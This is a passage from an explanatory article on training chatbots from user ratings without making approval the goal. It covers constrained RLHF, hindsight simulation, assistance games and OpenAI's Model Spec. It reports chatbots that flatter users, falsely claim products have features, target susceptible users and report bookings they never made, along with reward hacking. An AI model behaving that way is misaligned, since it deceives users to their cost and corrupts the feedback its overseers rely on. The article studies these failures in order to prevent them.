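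To measure long-term effects, the company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. It has to keep counting everyone it originally assigned to either version, including those who leave. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are happy, and a new version drives away 200 of the 300 who are not. If the company counts only the remaining 800, satisfaction appears to rise from 70% to 87.5%, although no one has become happier.

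The longer such a comparison runs, the less one can learn from it about any single change, because the new version will have had many updates by then. A long comparison also keeps some people on a product that may be worse. If the company tracks only usage, as Chai did, it learns whether users came back, but they may do so out of habit.

To find out whether users are better off, a company needs information from outside the product, such as an exam mark or whether a customer had to call again about the same problem. For advice about a marriage, there may be no such record, and the company can only ask the user. The user could still answer favorably if the chatbot has changed what they want.

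### Which measures catch which failures

Cost limits how often a developer can use the better measures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend cheap tests after every change, and a full check of task outcomes when the judge or simulator changes or when two candidates are close. The cheapest test records whether the conversation reached its end. It caught every conversation that broke off midway, but 96.5% of the failures in their main experiment had ended normally, so it missed them.

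| Failure | Measures that can miss it | Combination that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it made a booking but didn't | Ratings, votes, judges that see only the text | A check of the database, plus a person to review cases where the check and the customer disagree |
| The task succeeds but the conversation is tedious or rude | Outcome checks | Outcome checks plus users' ratings |
| The chatbot repeats or contradicts itself | Scores for single replies | Side-by-side comparison of whole conversations |
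| The agent copes badly with terse or angry people | Tests with simulated users | Simulated users plus a smaller trial with real ones |
| The chatbot flatters users | Ratings, votes, short A/B tests | A test written for flattery, plus experts who read conversations and can block a release |
| A small group comes to harm | Any average | Separate results for vulnerable groups, plus a search for rare harmful conversations |
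| Users lose a skill or come to depend on the chatbot | Everything measured during the conversation | A long-running comparison group plus a measure from outside the product |

If a company checked outcomes, collected ratings and ran simulations but never followed up with its users, it would still release the homework chatbot that lowers exam marks.

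## How can feedback be used without making it the goal?

Ignoring users' ratings would discard information, such as which replies annoyed people. Several proposals keep the ratings but give them a smaller or different role in training.

| Remedy | Role of the rating | Tests so far | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Counts only among replies that are helpful enough | Recorded replies, reward models and human evaluators | A reliable measure of helpfulness |
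| Hindsight feedback | Comes after the consequences | Training with simulated raters, then a trial with 200 recruited people | Accurate outcomes, real or simulated |
| Assistance game | Serves as evidence of what the user wants | Building tasks in Minecraft, with simulated and real partners | A correct model of how people behave |
| Written standard | Gives way where it conflicts with the text | Public use at OpenAI, with no separate measurement of its effect | Training that rewards following the text |

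### Weights and constraints

Meta's researchers multiplied the rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts by fixed weights, so a gain in approval can make up for a loss of helpfulness. Suppose someone asks whether a cover letter is ready to send, and the letter names the wrong company. The table shows invented scores between 0 and 1 for three possible replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Weighted sum, half each | Approval, counted only if helpfulness is at least 0.7 |
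|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the letter | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Does not count |
| Points out the mistake bluntly | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Points out the mistake and says what works | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum gives the highest score to the reply that lets the user send the letter to the wrong company. The constraint rules that reply out, and the kinder of the two useful replies is then chosen for its higher approval.

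Any weight on approval between 0.2 and about 0.47 would also make the third reply win. But a weight only sets how much extra approval makes up for a loss of helpfulness. At a weight of 0.3, an extra 0.35 of approval still offsets a loss of 0.15 in helpfulness, so a system that finds more pleasing forms of praise can become less useful without lowering its reward.

Han and colleagues suggest a constraint of this kind for Meta's chatbot, which had learned to say goodbye too often. Hearts would count only when the helpfulness score was high. They expect the helpfulness model to give a "bye" a high score when the user is leaving and a low score when it comes turn after turn, but they left the experiment to future work. A developer would also need a rule for messages, such as gibberish, to which no reply scores well, because the constraint would rule out every reply.

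### When the limit applies to an average

Research on constrained training mostly limits an average. In Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, one model learns to score helpfulness and another learns to score harm. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a general version, in which the developer sets weights for some objectives and minimum scores for others. With approval *A* as the objective and a minimum *b* for helpfulness *H*, the problem is

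$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[A(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[H(x,y)] \ge b$$

A common way to solve it is to move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[A] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[H]-b)$$

and raises *λ* whenever average helpfulness falls below *b*. In the cover-letter example with *b* = 0.7, *λ* settles at about 1.14. At that value, praise and tactful criticism have the same combined score, and the best policy mixes them, praising the faulty letter one time in seven. Average helpfulness is then exactly 0.7. A limit on the average therefore works like a weighted sum in which training finds the weights.

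A system that can tell which users most enjoy flattery gains the most approval by flattering them, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did with the susceptible 2%. A limit on every reply would prevent this, provided the helpfulness score is right. Some successors to Safe RLHF also go beyond limiting the average harm score. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, and HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the limit holds.

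*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes limiting the discounted sum of costs over all turns of a conversation. This limit would include harm that builds up gradually, which a limit on single replies can miss.

The published tests provide little evidence about user approval. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds. Human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful, but the scores for helpfulness and harm came from annotators' judgements, not from the reactions of people using a product.

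*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses helpfulness as the constraint, on recorded replies from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The new policy has to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness between the starting policy and one that always picks the top-scoring reply. The new policy only shifts probability between two existing replies. Learned reward models supply both the training signal and the final scores, so the test will not reveal errors in those models.

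A constraint can also cap the rating reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements a 2023 method of this kind by Moskovitz and colleagues. The researchers first train without any penalty for drift and plot the reward against scores from a more trusted "gold" model, to find the point beyond which a higher reward no longer means better replies. They then train a new policy to reach that point while staying as close as possible to the original model. In the earlier example with three possible replies, that would mean training to a reward of about 0.61 and no higher.

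Knowing when to stop optimising requires a trusted measure, and nobody has a gold model of considered judgement. A helpfulness threshold has the same weakness, because the fierce resignation letter would pass it if annotators liked the letter as much as the user did.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rater's judgment in *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After a conversation, a simulated user acts on the advice, a language model simulates what happens next, and then the rater gives a verdict.

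The argument for waiting compares two averages. Let *s* be the true situation, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and *U(s)* the value to the user of what they go on to do. The chatbot leaves the user in a state of mind *z*, with a belief *b(s|z)* about the situation. An immediate rating reflects the first average below, and hindsight replaces it with the second:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot|z)}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}[U(s)]$$

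Here *P^W* is the distribution of situations in the world model, the program that simulates outcomes. The chatbot's claim that the television has 8K resolution changes *b* and raises *V*_now, but it doesn't change *P^W* as long as the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. The chatbot can then gain only by influencing what the user buys, and a purchase that doesn't meet the user's needs lowers the rating.

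Liang and colleagues tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, each simulated customer had a requirement and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot could see the table listing each product's price and eight features. Some entries were blank, so the chatbot sometimes had to say it didn't know. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. Each task supplied 10,000 such comparisons for training.

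The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B after reinforcement learning. In the hindsight condition, the customer learned whether the product met the requirement. True value was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, −1 to 1 | True value, −1 to 1 |
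|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement, and they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the televisions had. The chatbot trained with hindsight said so, but the one trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had it.

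The researchers then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B in a study of 200 people recruited online, each given one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked for information, received prewritten answers from one of the models, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

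| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome did not distinguish the two chatbots, so a company that used those ratings in an A/B test would have no reason to prefer the better one. The ratings correlated with true value for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but the correlation was not significant for the other.

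Training only on shopping conversations also affected performance on other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The participants tested finished models that had been trained only on feedback from simulated raters. They also shopped with assigned requirements and didn't have to live with a television afterward. Still, the study is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, because real people believed the misleading answers and changed their ratings when they learned the truth.

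### How good does the simulation have to be?

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no reason to mislead the user, because the model's errors do not depend on what the chatbot says. True value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 with the smaller simulator, which supports this argument.

But the chatbot can still pick up the simulator's errors. If the simulator predicts that most new restaurants succeed, hindsight ratings will reward the chatbot for telling people to open one. Users who follow that advice could lose their savings even if the chatbot never lies to them. In the shopping task, the simulator only had to work out whether a listed product met a stated requirement, but for the resignation letter it would have to predict the employer's response, the job market and how the user would feel a month later.

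The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the rater sees more of the future, and that the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

after *N* steps of hindsight. With *γ* = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no future can be worth more than 10 in total. The maximum error is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is accurate. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated, many-stage situations will need a simulation that adapts to the user and the setting.

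Using real consequences avoids the simulator's errors, but the developer has to wait for them and persuade users to report them. Neither kind of hindsight helps when a reply has changed the standards by which the user judges the outcome, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theory.

### Ratings as clues to a hidden goal

With constraints or hindsight, the system is still trained to raise a score that someone gives. In an assistance game, the system treats the score only as evidence of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), two years after Fern and colleagues published a similar model.

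The game has two players, a human H and an assistant R. The hidden variable *θ* describes what the human wants. The human knows it, while the assistant starts with a prior *P(θ)*. At each step both act, the state changes according to *T(s′|s,a^H,a^R)*, and both players receive the same reward. They try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

In a conversation, *a^R* is the assistant's reply and *a^H* is anything the user does, including giving a thumbs-up. The assistant is rewarded only when its reply serves *θ*, so getting a thumbs-up does not in itself earn a reward.

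*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, explains that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP. The original work also proved that people don't always help the assistant most by acting as they would alone. They may help it more by teaching. For instance, a user might teach the assistant what they wanted by giving a thumbs-down to a pleasant reply that missed the point.

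### One thumbs-up as evidence

Take the user who asked for a resignation letter. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that the user wants to leave and a 60% chance that they want better pay. It writes the fierce letter, and the user presses thumbs-up. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta\mid\text{thumbs-up}) \propto P(\text{thumbs-up}\mid\theta,\text{reply})\;P(\theta)$$

A fierce letter is satisfying to read whether the user wants to leave or wants better pay, so the two groups might press the button at similar rates, say 3% and 2%. Multiplying these rates by the prior probabilities of 40% and 60% gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 and 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. A press therefore raises the probability that the user wants to leave only from 40% to 50%.

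The assistant can use this belief to choose its next action. Suppose helping with the right goal earns a reward of 5, and helping someone resign who wanted better pay earns −10. Asking a question subtracts 1 and always gets a clear answer, so the expected reward for asking is 5 − 1 = 4. The expected reward for going ahead with the resignation is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5. So the assistant should ask what the user wants the letter to achieve, even though it has just received a thumbs-up.

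The weak point is the 2% estimate of how often people praise a reply that doesn't serve their goal. If the developer assumes 0.1% instead, the same thumbs-up raises the probability that the user wants to leave to 95%. Going ahead is then worth about 4.3, more than asking, so the assistant helps the user lose their job.

More feedback makes this worse. If the user likes a second draft and the same percentages apply, the mistaken assistant becomes 99.8% sure, while one with the right percentages reaches 60%. A system that maximised thumbs-ups would also have got this wrong. But an assistant confident in a wrong belief has no reason to ask the question that would correct it, and a developer may trust it more because it is supposed to account for uncertainty.

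Developers cannot work out the right percentages from ratings alone, because different combinations of goals and rating habits can produce the same ratings, as with ImplicitRM's copied replies. They would have to ask some users what they wanted and compare their answers with their ratings. Users' rating habits may then change as the product changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to developers in 2017. In inverse reward design, the system treats the reward it was given as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer chose to reward hearts with ordinary conversations in mind, that reward would be weak evidence of what the designer wanted from a chatbot that has learned to say goodbye all day. The 2018 survey reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments.

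### AssistanceZero

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier assistance games took place in simple grid worlds and had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper's new game takes place in Minecraft, where a person wants to build a particular structure and the assistant has to infer the plan from the person's actions. There are about 10^400 possible goals, far too many to list with a probability for each.

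AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible futures. In simulation, it did better than standard reinforcement learning and imitation of human helpers. In a study with people, it also reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

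The huge number of possible goals had been an obvious objection to the approach since the voicemail system, and this result shows that it doesn't rule the approach out. But a program can count how many blocks of a building match the plan, and there is no comparable way to measure whether a resignation letter served its writer. People also reveal more about their goal as they place blocks than when they type a single vague request.

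The theory is unfinished too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that existing algorithms perform well in tests but have not been proven to learn optimal play, and that computing the best joint strategy is intractable in general. Part of the difficulty is that the user and the assistant need a shared convention. If a user presses thumbs-up to say thanks and the assistant reads it as "this was my goal", they can cooperate badly even though they want the same thing.

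### Standards that rank the user's aims above approval

A developer can also write down what the chatbot should do when approval and the user's aims diverge. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The revision it announced on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Under the revision, models should serve what people value, and people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that.

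According to the OpenAI Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The Spec therefore tells the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these when appropriate. The model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

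For the resignation letter, the chatbot would point out that quitting may not lead to better pay, ask what the user hopes to achieve, and write the letter if they still want it. It would use considered judgement to choose what to mention, but leave the decision to the user.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, the model should also adapt its style to users' preferences but approach questions objectively by default. It may take a side if a user explicitly asks, but not just because it thinks the user wants to hear that side. Under such a rule, ratings could reasonably influence how cheerful a reply sounds, but not whether it calls a bad plan good.

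### When the text and the reward disagree

OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*, published before GPT-4.5 came out, reported that the company wanted models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of giving praise. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published standards, uses the update as an example of the gap between those standards and how models behave.

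A written standard such as the Spec can influence a model through its training data, its reward or its prompt, but publishing the standard changes none of these. A grader given the Spec may score honest criticism higher, but a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can outweigh that score, as it outweighed the primary reward in the earlier GPT-4o example. Putting the standard in the prompt during training would not change the rewards, and the model might learn to ignore it. The standard can override user feedback only if it has a large enough weight in the reward, is part of the constraint, or can be used to block a release. OpenAI's launch rules now allow a release to be blocked over problems with behaviour.

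Even then, someone has to judge whether replies comply. OpenAI tests its models on prompts that other models help to write and at least one researcher reviews. A grader model compares each reply with the Spec and a short note on the main point, such as that a request for a haiku should produce only one haiku. The company says the Spec should be enough in theory, but the notes make grading more accurate. This suggests that graders sometimes misapply the Spec, presumably more often when judging flattery than when checking a reply to a haiku request.

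Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and says it is exploring training methods to teach the values behind it. OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the Spec, so the Spec's effect on real conversations is unknown.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. If the user has heard the warning about resigning and asks for the letter again, the Spec's answer is fairly clear. It is less clear whether the chatbot should have warned a user who said at the start that they had thought it through. Complaints from users who did not want the warning would be useful evidence on this, even if nobody trained the chatbot to minimise them.
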